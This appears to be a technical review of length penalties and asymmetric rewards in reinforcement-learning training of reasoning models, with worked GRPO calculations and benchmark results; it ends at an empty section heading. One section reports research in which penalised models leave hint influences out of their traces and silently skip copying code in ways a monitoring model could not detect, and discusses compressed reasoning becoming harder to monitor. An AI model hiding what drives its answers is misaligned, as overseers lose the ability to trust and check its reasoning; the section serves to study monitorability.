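# Asymmetric rewards for penalising wasted reasoning while protecting productive exploration in reinforcement learning

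## How reasoning models are trained and where tokens are wasted

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace's length is measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but it has also produced models that write far more than many problems need. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, asked one such model what 1+1 is and got more than a page of reasoning.

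Extra tokens use computing time and delay the answer. The simplest remedy is a uniform length penalty, which deducts a small amount from the reward for every token. But hard problems often need long working, and the penalty applies to that working too. Asymmetric rewards aim to penalise useless tokens but not useful ones. Some depend on whether the answer was right, some on how hard the problem is, and some on where in the trace the tokens fall. Another family gives the model some reward for giving up.

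### From a checked answer to an update

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the problem plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. A complete attempt, called a rollout, ends when the model stops or reaches a maximum number of tokens. A verifiable reward scores the whole rollout using a program that compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. One of the paper's test problems asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117, and any rollout that ends in 117 earns the full reward, whatever came before it. A right answer therefore earns the same after 50 tokens as after 2,000. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026)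 identifies this as the reason ordinary training does not encourage brevity.

The update needs a number for each rollout that sets how strongly to encourage or discourage it. This number is the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method of computing it that most work on reasoning length now uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of rollouts for the same problem (64 of them in that paper), and the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

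Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token in the rollout receives this same value. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go, whereas GRPO saves that memory by comparing each attempt with the rest of its group, as *Learning When to Think* (2026) explains. If every reward in a group is the same, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes the usual tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage in the group is then zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

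In this example, four rollouts on one problem each have a limit of 8,000 tokens. Rollout D reaches the limit without an answer, so it counts as wrong.

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | right | 1 | +1 |
| B | 6,000 | right | 1 | +1 |
| C | 3,000 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 8,000 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The calculation ignores length, so B gets the same +1 as A despite using three times as many tokens.

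Length does affect the next step, because the original GRPO loss divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse the effect in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Each token of A gets a push of 1/2,000 and each token of B only 1/6,000, which favours short right answers. Each token of C gets −1/3,000 and each token of D only −1/8,000, so the loss discourages the long wrong answer less than the short one. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length, and in their experiments it kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer over training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong rollouts roughly balance within a single GRPO step, so the bias matters little there, and that the problem is worse in GSPO, a related algorithm that weighs and clips whole sequences. Both can be true,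 since a slight bias in each step may still add up over a run. Dr. GRPO also removes the mild push towards short right answers, so it leaves no preference about length.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. With that division, if only A had been right, the mean reward would be 0.25, the standard deviation about 0.43, and A's advantage +1.73 instead of +1. The division thus gives more weight in the update to problems that nearly every rollout gets right or nearly every rollout gets wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out this side effect.

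### The benchmarks

Four sets of mathematics problems recur throughout this work. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, with over a thousand in its test set. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 harder problems from a larger collection, MATH. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) supply a few dozen contest problems, and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder again. *S-GRPO* (2025) reports results on all four for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after training with a length penalty on right answers:

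| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.4 | 1,062 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 2,451 |
| AMC 2023 | 86.9 | 3,540 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 7,464 |

Without such training, the same model used about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 and 14,000 on AIME 2024 in Arora and Zanette's tests. This model and the 1.5-billion-parameter version are among the models that researchers in this field use most, according to Zhu and Li's 2025 survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*. Most of the evidence therefore concerns small open models.

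AIME is the most important benchmark for judging whether a penalty harms performance on hard problems, but each year's set has only 30 problems, split across two exams of 15, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. For a model that solves about half of them, a single pass over the set has a standard error of up to nine points. Researchers usually average over several runs of each problem (ten in Arora and Zanette's work, sixteen in *S-GRPO*). This reduces random variation from sampling but not the uncertainty from having so few problems, so a difference of two or three points between methods on AIME is weak evidence on its own.

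### Three kinds of waste

A model wastes tokens when it keeps reasoning after it has settled on an answer, repeats itself, or works on a problem it cannot solve.

The first of these is the easiest to measure. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that, across five reasoning models, 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens came after the model had already reached its final answer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) took 16 traces per question from each of six models, cut every trace into steps averaging about 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens for each trace. On average, 64.3 per cent of the tokens came after the curve had first reached its highest point. The share was 78.8 per cent on MATH-500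 and 57.2 per cent on the AIME papers of 2024 to 2026. Early steps raised accuracy more often than they lowered it, while later ones mostly left it unchanged.

The higher figure includes traces from which the model never answers correctly, as well as needless checking. The formula that Guan and colleagues use scores such a trace at 100 per cent, because its best accuracy, zero, is already reached before the first token. They also report that accuracy at the end of a trace is 9.03 points below its peak. Some of that gap comes from chance variation among the 16 answers, because the peak can never be lower than the end point. However, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) provides separate evidence that continued reasoning can do harm, as it finds a non-trivial number of traces that go from a right answer to a wrong one.

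Some of the reasoning after the first right answer is useful. Zhu and Li describe a measure called outcome efficiency, which divides the number of tokens up to the first right answer by the total. A 5,000-token trace that first reaches the right answer after 1,000 tokens scores 20 per cent. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) marks nearly the same point, the first sentence at which a checker can confirm a right answer, but does not assume that every later token is redundant. This caution is justified because the model has no answer key while it writes, and a check that proves unnecessary on one problem catches a mistake on another.

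Repetition is a cruder form of waste. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models 32,000 tokens for each of a large set of programming tasks and counted how often the reasoning used up all the tokens before the model wrote any code. On several pairings of model and benchmark, this happened in more than half of the attempts. Of the traces that overflowed, 94 per cent contained a loop, strictly defined as a repeating stretch of at least 2,000 characters with three or more full cycles.

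*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) suggests that models can loop when they fail to distinguish a useful next step from similar ones. For example, the training data might take the useful step 70 per cent of the time and go back to the start 30 per cent of the time. A model that cannot tell the useful step from four others would divide the 70 per cent among all five, giving each 14 per cent. Going back is then the most likely single action, so a model that always takes the most likely action goes back every time. In one AIME trace, a small model kept restating how the problem defined a word until it was stuck on a single sentence. When the researchers gave the text before the final loop to the larger model that had served as its teacher, the larger model made progress. Models loop more on harder problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenThinker3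 looped in 51 per cent of its responses to the hardest third of AIME problems and 13 per cent of its responses to the easiest third.

Both sets of looping figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Pipis and colleagues found that loops largely disappear as sampling becomes more random. Training runs normally sample with a good deal of randomness, so they will produce fewer outright loops than these percentages suggest. They will still produce long traces, because the small models still wrote much more than their teacher even when they no longer looped.

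Models also waste tokens on problems beyond their ability. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls these attempts futile reasoning when they look plausible but end in a wrong answer or never end. Trimming the end of such a trace is not enough, because none of it leads to a solution. But these problems are hard to identify. With four attempts per group, a model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail every attempt in about two groups out of three, and its rewards in those groups are identical to those of a model that can't solve the problem at all.

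GRPO does nothing to discourage waste inside a successful rollout. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLORE* that useless segments of a correct answer receive credit along with the useful ones. If B used its last 3,000 tokens for rechecking, the update makes that rechecking more likely too.

### Long searches that succeed

B may equally have spent those tokens trying two approaches that failed before finding one that worked. Such productive exploration accounts for much of what reasoning models can do on hard problems. Min and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt makes the model skip its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 90.0 to 79.0 per cent on MATH-500, but from 50.0 to 20.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a loss of nine problems out of 30. The stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost under three points on MATH-500 and 23 on AIME 2024. Because the test compares full reasoning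 with none, it shows that removing reasoning lowers accuracy far more on hard problems, but not how much of the length was necessary. Twist and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming, where models that often overflowed were competitive with reasoning switched off, while the larger models gained substantially from reasoning on harder tasks.

Length alone does not distinguish such a search from a futile one. Wrong answers often have longer traces than right ones, as the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, and in the four-rollout example they average 5,500 tokens against 4,000. But B is right and twice as long as C, which is wrong. The wording of a trace also helps somewhat. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces on AIME 2024 and found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong traces than in right ones of similar length, with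 signs such as circular rephrasing and phrases like "wait, no". However, these are only differences in rate, and a model about to correct a real mistake may well write "wait, no" too.

### What can stand in for "wasted"

An ordinary training run observes only whether the final answer was right, how many tokens it took, and how the other rollouts on the same problem turned out. None of these identifies a wasted token. Every design therefore needs a stand-in, something a program can compute during training and that tends to go with waste. These are the main ones:

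- A uniform length penalty takes length itself as the sign of waste, so B pays three times as much as A.
- Rules based on the outcome treat length differently in right and wrong answers; a correct-only penalty, for instance, charges for length in right answers and ignores it in wrong ones.
- Arora and Zanette compare each right answer with the average length of the right answers to the same problem, and *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes relatives of this idea that use the shortest and longest rollouts in the group or compare answers in pairs.
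- Rules based on the solve rate, the share of the group that got the problem right, treat a long trace as more wasteful on an easy problem than on a hard one.
- Rules that work inside the trace look for the point where a right answer first appears, or, like *CLORE*, use a second model to find and delete repetition and surplus checking.
- Where the model has the option of giving up, a wrong answer stands for waste, because a refusal would have scored higher.
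- Some designs mark what to protect instead, and take high-entropy tokens, those where the model is most uncertain what to write next, as signs of exploration.
- A hard token limit, the method of *DLER* (2025), treats everything past a fixed length as waste, and softer versions begin to deduct reward shortly before the limit.

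## One length penalty for every answer, and why it costs accuracy on hard problems

The uniform length penalty is the easiest of these designs to add to a training run, because it needs only a token count. Each rollout's reward becomes:

r = c − λℓ/L

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of tokens in the rollout, L is the token limit, and λ sets the price of length. At λ = 0.3, a rollout that uses the whole limit loses 0.3 whether or not it solves the problem. The four rollouts from the earlier example, with their limit of 8,000 tokens, now score as follows:

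| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | right | 0.925 | +1.13 | +1 |
| B | 6,000 | right | 0.775 | +0.85 | +1 |
| C | 3,000 | wrong | −0.113 | −0.81 | −1 |
| D | 8,000 | wrong | −0.300 | −1.16 | −1 |

In this group the penalty works much as intended. Both right answers keep a positive advantage, and the shorter one gets more. As long as λ is below 1, no right answer can score below a wrong one. But the penalty also gives a wrong answer reached after 3,000 tokens a higher advantage than one reached after 8,000, although neither is useful.

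A single length penalty can favour guessing on hard problems that the model can solve only by searching. Suppose a model can either guess at once or search for all 8,000 tokens, which incurs a penalty of 0.3. Searching earns more on average only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 30 percentage points. If the model solves a problem one time in five after a full search and never by guessing, the search earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, while the guess earns about 0.

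Models use more tokens on harder problems. In *The Overthinker's DIET*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model before any length training and found that its average answer was steadily longer on problems it solved less often. They argue that one penalty weight for all problems will either cut necessary reasoning on the hard ones or leave waste on the easy ones.

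Penalising only rollouts that exceed a fixed budget does not remove the difficulty. *LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers such a penalty, with a length term of min(0, 1 − ℓ/budget). If the budget is 4,000 tokens, rollout A has no penalty and rollout B has a length term of −0.5, even if B needed every token. If the budget is 8,000, B avoids the penalty, but so does a rollout that uses 7,000 tokens to answer 1+1.

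### Why a smaller penalty can still have full force

The obvious remedy is to lower λ. In GRPO this fails whenever every answer in the group is wrong, as in this group of four:

| Tokens | Reward at λ = 0.3 | Reward at λ = 0.003 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.075 | −0.00075 | +1.34 |
| 4,000 | −0.150 | −0.00150 | +0.45 |
| 6,000 | −0.225 | −0.00225 | −0.45 |
| 8,000 | −0.300 | −0.00300 | −1.34 |

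This group would have no effect on the model without a length penalty, but a penalty of any size makes it produce a full-strength update that only trains the model to write shorter answers.

Wei and colleagues derive the reason. They write the reward as a weighted sum of a correctness term and a length term, r = λ_c·r_c + λ_ℓ·r_ℓ. The uniform penalty is the case where λ_c is 1, λ_ℓ is λ and r_ℓ is −ℓ/L. If every answer in the group is right, r_c is 1 throughout, so

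mean(r) = λ_c + λ_ℓ·mean(r_ℓ) and std(r) = λ_ℓ·std(r_ℓ)

Subtracting the mean removes λ_c, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ_ℓ:

A = (r_ℓ − mean(r_ℓ)) / std(r_ℓ)

If every answer is wrong, the correctness term is zero and the same cancellation follows. For the uniform penalty, the limit L also cancels, leaving only each rollout's length relative to the others. The tiny constant in the denominator prevents exact cancellation, but it matters only when λ is so small that the differences between rewards are about the size of that constant.

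Four right answers of the same lengths would therefore get the same four advantages. The 8,000-token right answer would get −1.34, so the update would discourage it more than it discouraged the wrong rollout D in the mixed group.

The size of the update also does not depend on how much the lengths differ. Four wrong answers of 2,000, 2,001, 2,002 and 2,003 tokens get the same advantages as the group in the table. This is a problem because the pressure to shorten does not ease as the answers get shorter and more alike. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* overstates this as divergence, with advantages growing towards infinity as the lengths converge. An advantage in a group of n rollouts cannot exceed √(n − 1), which is 1 for the two-rollout case in the paper's proof and about 3.9 for a group of 16.

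Suppose, as an extreme case, that 15 of 16 rollouts on a hard problem run to the token limit and the other stops at 7,000 tokens with a wrong answer. With the length penalty, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single right answer among 16 would get without the penalty. GRPO would thus encourage stopping early as strongly as it would encourage finding the only right answer.

How often such groups occur depends on the solve rate. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 rollouts fail is (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 2.8 per cent at a solve rate of 20 per cent, 18.5 per cent at 10 per cent and 44 per cent at 5 per cent. Likewise, the chance that all 16 succeed is 44 per cent at a solve rate of 95 per cent. At intermediate solve rates, nearly all groups contain both right and wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* calculates that 99.7 per cent do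 at a solve rate of 70 per cent.

In mixed groups λ does count, but how much it counts still varies with the solve rate. Chen and colleagues show that the weight of the length term in the advantage is approximately

λ / √(p(1 − p) + λ²s²)

where p is the share of right answers in the group and s is the standard deviation of ℓ/L. The derivation assumes that length and correctness vary independently within a group, which is only roughly true because wrong answers tend to be longer. If s is 0.28, as in the group of four wrong answers, one standard deviation of extra length lowers the advantage by these amounts:

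| Right answers out of 16 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 1 or 15 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0 or 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reducing λ tenfold cuts the pressure to shorten answers about tenfold on problems that the model solves half the time, but doesn't change it on problems that the model always fails. A smaller uniform penalty therefore puts a larger share of the pressure on the problems that the model always fails.

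Two changes would let λ control the strength of the penalty again. One is to compute separate advantages for correctness and length, then combine them using the chosen weight, as Chen and colleagues do. With a weight of 0.3, the four wrong answers would get +0.40, +0.13, −0.13 and −0.40. In their training runs, as answers became shorter, this version stayed more accurate than the usual one at every penalty strength they tried. The other change is to drop the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The advantages would then be about +0.11, +0.04, −0.04 and −0.11 at λ = 0.3, and a hundredth of those values at λ = 0.003.

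Neither change stops a uniform penalty from reducing the reward for longer failed searches. Wei and colleagues also doubt that any fixed penalty weight suits a whole training run, because the penalty can shorten answers early on, before the model has learned to solve the problems, and later the answers become so similar in length that their lengths provide little information.

### What happened in long training runs

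*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tested the uniform formula by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, λ = 0.3 and a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. It then tested the model with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with mean tokens in brackets. MATH-Hard contains the harder competition problems from MATH, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad-style problems.

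| Benchmark | Before training | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8 (5,553) | 86.8 (3,279) | 68.0 (561) |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4 (7,958) | 77.8 (5,186) | 40.2 (965) |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3 (9,579) | 54.2 (7,150) | 32.5 (1,222) |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 (13,298) | 30.0 (11,643) | 0.0 (1,810) |

By step 400, the penalty had removed 41 per cent of the tokens on MATH-500 but only 12 per cent on AIME 2025, so the model was still adjusting for difficulty even though the penalty did not. By step 1,200, the cut was between 86 and 90 per cent on every benchmark. The model had lost about a quarter of its accuracy on MATH-500 and nearly half on MATH-Hard. On AIME 2025 it went from solving nine of the 30 problems to solving none, a drop too large for the benchmark's small size to explain. Researchers call this combination of very short answers and sharply lower accuracy "collapse".

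Under the reward formula with λ = 0.3, shorter answers make up for the lost accuracy on AIME 2025 but not on the easier MATH-500 problems. On MATH-500, the average reward works out at about 0.68 before training, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at step 1,200, so the collapsed model did worse than the untrained one even on the reward it was trained to maximise. This is consistent with the cancellation, which keeps full pressure on length even when there is little left to save. On AIME 2025, the same calculation gives −0.19, −0.13 and −0.07, though these figures are rougher because many of the answers were longer than training allowed.

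The study's format bonus may also have encouraged early stopping. Every run included an extra point for a properly formatted answer, which a rollout missed if it reached the limit before answering. The bonus cannot explain the collapse by itself, because a run with the same bonus and no length penalty kept its accuracy.

Dai, Liu and Si (2025) had already reported the pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*. They trained it with a length penalty on every problem, and its accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. By the end of the run, its answers were 89.9 per cent shorter and its mean accuracy on five benchmarks was 13.42 points lower. The penalty was not fully uniform, because it applied only to right answers. A right answer earned between 0.8 and 1, depending on how its length compared with that of the other right answers to the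 same problem, and a wrong answer earned 0 at any length.

They proposed a change called GRPO-λ, in which λ stands for a share of the problems and not for the price of length. At each step it ranks the groups in the batch by solve rate and applies the penalty only to the top 20 per cent. The remaining groups get the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. These were the results, again with mean tokens in brackets:

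| Benchmark | Before training | Penalty on all problems, early checkpoint | Penalty on all problems, full run | GRPO-λ, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 (2,370) | 95.4 (1,323) | 94.6 (250) | 95.5 (1,114) |
| MATH-500 | 93.4 (5,577) | 94.2 (2,874) | 86.0 (507) | 96.0 (2,990) |
| AIME 2024 | 74.1 (15,326) | 71.9 (9,266) | 32.1 (2,037) | 74.4 (8,714) |

The collapsed model lost less than one point on GSM8K and 42 points on AIME 2024. A developer who tested it only on easy problems would have seen it use a tenth of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. GRPO-λ was still stable after 100 steps, with answers 47.3 per cent shorter than before training.

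### Uniformity, strength and training time

No experiment isolates how much of the loss comes from treating all answers alike, but several narrow it down.

Long training hurts accuracy only when combined with a length penalty. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, the run without a penalty still scored 88.8 per cent on MATH-500 after 1,000 steps. With the uniform penalty, stopping at step 400 would have avoided nearly all of the loss. A uniform penalty can therefore save many tokens with little or no measurable loss of accuracy, provided that someone tests the model on hard problems during training and stops it in time.

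A strong length penalty can do the most harm on hard problems even when it allows them longer answers. Chen and colleagues tested a penalty that set a longer target length for harder problems and was normalised separately from correctness. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced mean length across five benchmarks from 5,988 to 2,194 tokens. Accuracy fell from 83.1 to 73.5 per cent on MATH-500 and from 29.7 to 16.4 per cent on AIME 2024. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tried the uniform formula only at λ = 0.3, so it does not show whether a weaker version would have collapsed later or not at all.

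Training can also collapse when wrong answers are not penalised for their length. This happened with Dai and colleagues' penalty, and in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* one of two runs that penalised only right answers collapsed, while the other fell to 10.0 per cent on AIME 2025. So few runs give little evidence of how often each design fails.

Part of the evidence against treating easy and hard problems alike is that GRPO-λ scored 15 points higher than a length penalty applied to all problems, after the same number of training steps. But GRPO-λ penalised only a fifth of the groups, so the gain could come from much less length pressure overall rather than from the choice of which groups to penalise. Dai and colleagues do not report a run that penalised a random fifth, which would have separated the two explanations. The gap was also smaller when they compared answers of similar length. On AIME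 2024, the early checkpoint of the ordinary penalty scored 71.9 per cent with 9,266 tokens and GRPO-λ scored 74.4 per cent with 8,714, a difference of less than one problem.

There is better evidence that the form of the penalty affects accuracy at a given length. Chen and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with several methods and averaged the results over five benchmarks. A penalty from Kimi k1.5, which applies to long wrong answers as well as long right ones, reached 35.0 per cent accuracy with 4,050 tokens. Their own penalty, which uses difficulty-based targets, reached 47.4 per cent with fewer tokens (3,349) at a weight of 0.5. However, the methods differ in several other ways, and Chen and colleagues ran the competing method themselves with its published settings.

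A test outside mathematics gives a similar result. In the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), a team trained a model to predict a shopper's next search from recent browsing and purchases. Each version started from the same model and trained for the same length of time:

| Reward | Query quality (%) | Serious failures (%) | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5 | 8.5 | 52 |
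| Quality only | 73.2 | 3.6 | 62 |
| Quality minus a length penalty on every output | 64.8 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Length penalty only on good outputs above a fixed budget | 74.0 | 3.0 | 42 |

With the penalty on every output, quality reached 72.8 per cent early on with a median of six reasoning tokens, but by the end the model had almost stopped reasoning. Its queries scored higher for expression than under the quality-only reward, while their score for being grounded in the shopper's behaviour had halved. The last version in the table avoided this, but it both exempted poor outputs and stopped rewarding further cuts below the budget, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The reasoning here runs to tens of tokens, not thousands, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

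Some of the loss may also come from how the optimiser handles the penalty, and *DLER* attributes it more to poor optimisation than to the penalty itself. The MATH-500 sums also suggest this, since training moved the model to a point where its reward was lower than at an earlier checkpoint.

### What shorter reasoning reveals

People also read reasoning traces to see why a model acted as it did. A trace is faithful if it states what influenced the answer. A length penalty could make traces less faithful by encouraging the model to leave out some of those influences.

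In a common test, the experimenter gives the model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter checks whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. Arora and Zanette ran such a test on their models trained with a length penalty, searching the traces for words like "professor". They found that the traces acknowledged the hint less often as the penalty grew.

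Later experiments on the same models reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter definition of faithfulness. A trace counted as faithful only if a second model judged that it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace containing a mention of the professor followed by a promise to reason independently did not count. Faithfulness by this measure rose with the strength of the penalty, both in the original models and in two others that the experimenters trained, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. When the experimenters counted mentions instead, they reproduced Arora and Zanette's results for all but one model, so the disagreement comes mainly from the definition.

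Shorter traces accounted for only part of the rise in faithfulness. In the most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B, about 59 per cent of the rise remained after the experimenters allowed for the change in length, and they found no convincing explanation for this remainder. Because these runs penalised only right answers and did not divide by the standard deviation, they are indirect evidence about a uniform penalty. They also showed no collapse, so they do not show what happens to faithfulness in a model that has collapsed.

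The penalised model also took more shortcuts in the same experiments. Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelt word. Before training, the model checked every word and was right 94 per cent of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84 per cent of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. Each model had only about 100 trials, so the drop is suggestive but not conclusive.

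In a programming task, the model had to move one function out of a class and return the complete revised code. A heavily penalised version often made the change correctly but stopped before copying out the rest of the class. When the experimenters reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, performance recovered fully. The model was skipping only text that it would have copied unchanged. Although it acknowledged hints more often, its reasoning gave no sign of the decision to skip text, and a second model that read the traces could not detect it.

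Other work gives more reason for concern that compressing a model's reasoning can make it harder to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, include a model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after training compressed it. They at least partly reversed this with a further stage of training that rewarded traces for carrying information about the model's output.

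In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI examined the wider trend using two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raised the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise the second. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The study does not single out length penalties, but its first measure is relevant to them. A model that can work out more without writing loses less accuracy when a penalty shortens its trace, so developers are less likely to notice from a drop in accuracy that the trace has stopped showing the work.

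## Different length rules for right and wrong answers

If the same length penalty applies to right and wrong answers, a long wrong answer scores lower than a short one. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so the model learns only to prefer shorter ones. One remedy is a separate length rule for wrong answers. Researchers have tried ignoring the length of wrong answers, penalising only the long ones, and penalising the short ones most, reflecting different views of why the model failed.

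### Three rules for wrong answers

A correct-only penalty pays more for shorter right answers and gives every wrong answer the same reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* includes this version, with c, ℓ and L as before:

r = c + 0.3·c·(1 − ℓ/L)

The rule is based on the assumption that length is not a reliable sign of waste in a failed attempt, which may have been a long but sensible search. However, it gives the model no incentive to stop early on a problem it can't solve. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small general-purpose model, describes a length term of this kind and a separate repetition penalty that multiplies the reward for the answer. If a wrong answer earns zero, the multiplier has no effect, so loops in failed attempts go unpunished.

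A one-sided penalty takes reward away from long wrong answers but gives short ones no bonus. The best-known example comes from Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a large reasoning model. Each rollout gets a score based on where its length falls between the shortest and longest in its group:

λᵢ = 0.5 − (ℓᵢ − ℓmin) / (ℓmax − ℓmin)

A right answer receives λᵢ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives λᵢ if λᵢ is negative, and zero otherwise. A weight then sets how much this length term counts relative to correctness.

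*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-sided rule with a different score. It measures how many standard deviations a rollout's length lies from the group's mean, halves that number, reverses its sign and applies tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. This limits the score of a single very long rollout, but such a rollout also enlarges the standard deviation, so the other rollouts still get similar scores.

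The one-sided rule is based on the assumption that a long failure wasted tokens and a short failure deserves no credit. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) explains that its penalty covers wrong answers to keep the model from wasting tokens on problems too hard for a model of its size.

A reversed penalty takes the most from short wrong answers. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, introduced it as the cosine reward. The reward follows a smooth curve from one value at zero length (r₀) to another at the limit (r_L), and right and wrong answers have separate curves. A half-cosine with these end points is:

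r(ℓ) = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πℓ/L))

The reward falls with length for right answers and rises with length for wrong ones. A rollout that reaches the length limit gets a fixed penalty instead. The assumption is that the model answered wrongly because it stopped too soon, so it should think for longer when it is less likely to be right. AutoThink, a method Zhu and Li describe, also raises the reward for wrong answers as they get longer.

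The next table applies the three rules to the four-rollout example, with a weight of 0.3 on length. The end points of the cosine curves are illustrative: 1.3 to 1 for right answers, −0.3 to 0 for wrong ones, and −0.3 for reaching the limit. Each cell gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage.

| Rollout | Correct-only | One-sided (Kimi k1.5) | Reversed (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2,000 tokens, right | 1.225, +1.13 | 1.150, +1.16 | 1.256, +1.14 |
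| B: 6,000 tokens, right | 1.075, +0.87 | 0.950, +0.81 | 1.044, +0.84 |
| C: 3,000 tokens, wrong | 0, −1.00 | 0, −0.86 | −0.207, −0.93 |
| D: 8,000 tokens, wrong | 0, −1.00 | −0.150, −1.12 | −0.300, −1.06 |

The rules give similar advantages here because the gap between right and wrong answers dominates. The one-sided rule's advantages are close to the uniform penalty's, which were −0.81 for C and −1.16 for D. Under the cosine reward, D does badly only because it hit the length limit. If it had stopped at 7,900 tokens with a wrong answer, its advantage would have been −0.82 and C's would have been −1.15.

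The rules come apart when every answer in the group is wrong. These are the advantages for four wrong answers that all stop before the limit:

| Tokens | Correct-only | One-sided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | +0.82 | −1.31 |
| 3,000 | 0 | +0.82 | −0.54 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | +0.54 |
| 7,000 | 0 | −1.63 | +1.31 |

With a correct-only penalty, the model learns nothing from such a group. With the one-sided rule, the two shortest answers earn no length reward, but GRPO still makes both more likely because it compares each reward with the group's mean. The cap therefore stops short wrong answers from earning a length reward, but not from getting a positive advantage. The reversed rule trains the model, at full strength, to write longer wrong answers. As with the uniform penalty, lowering the weight changes none of these numbers.

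### Encouraging longer failures

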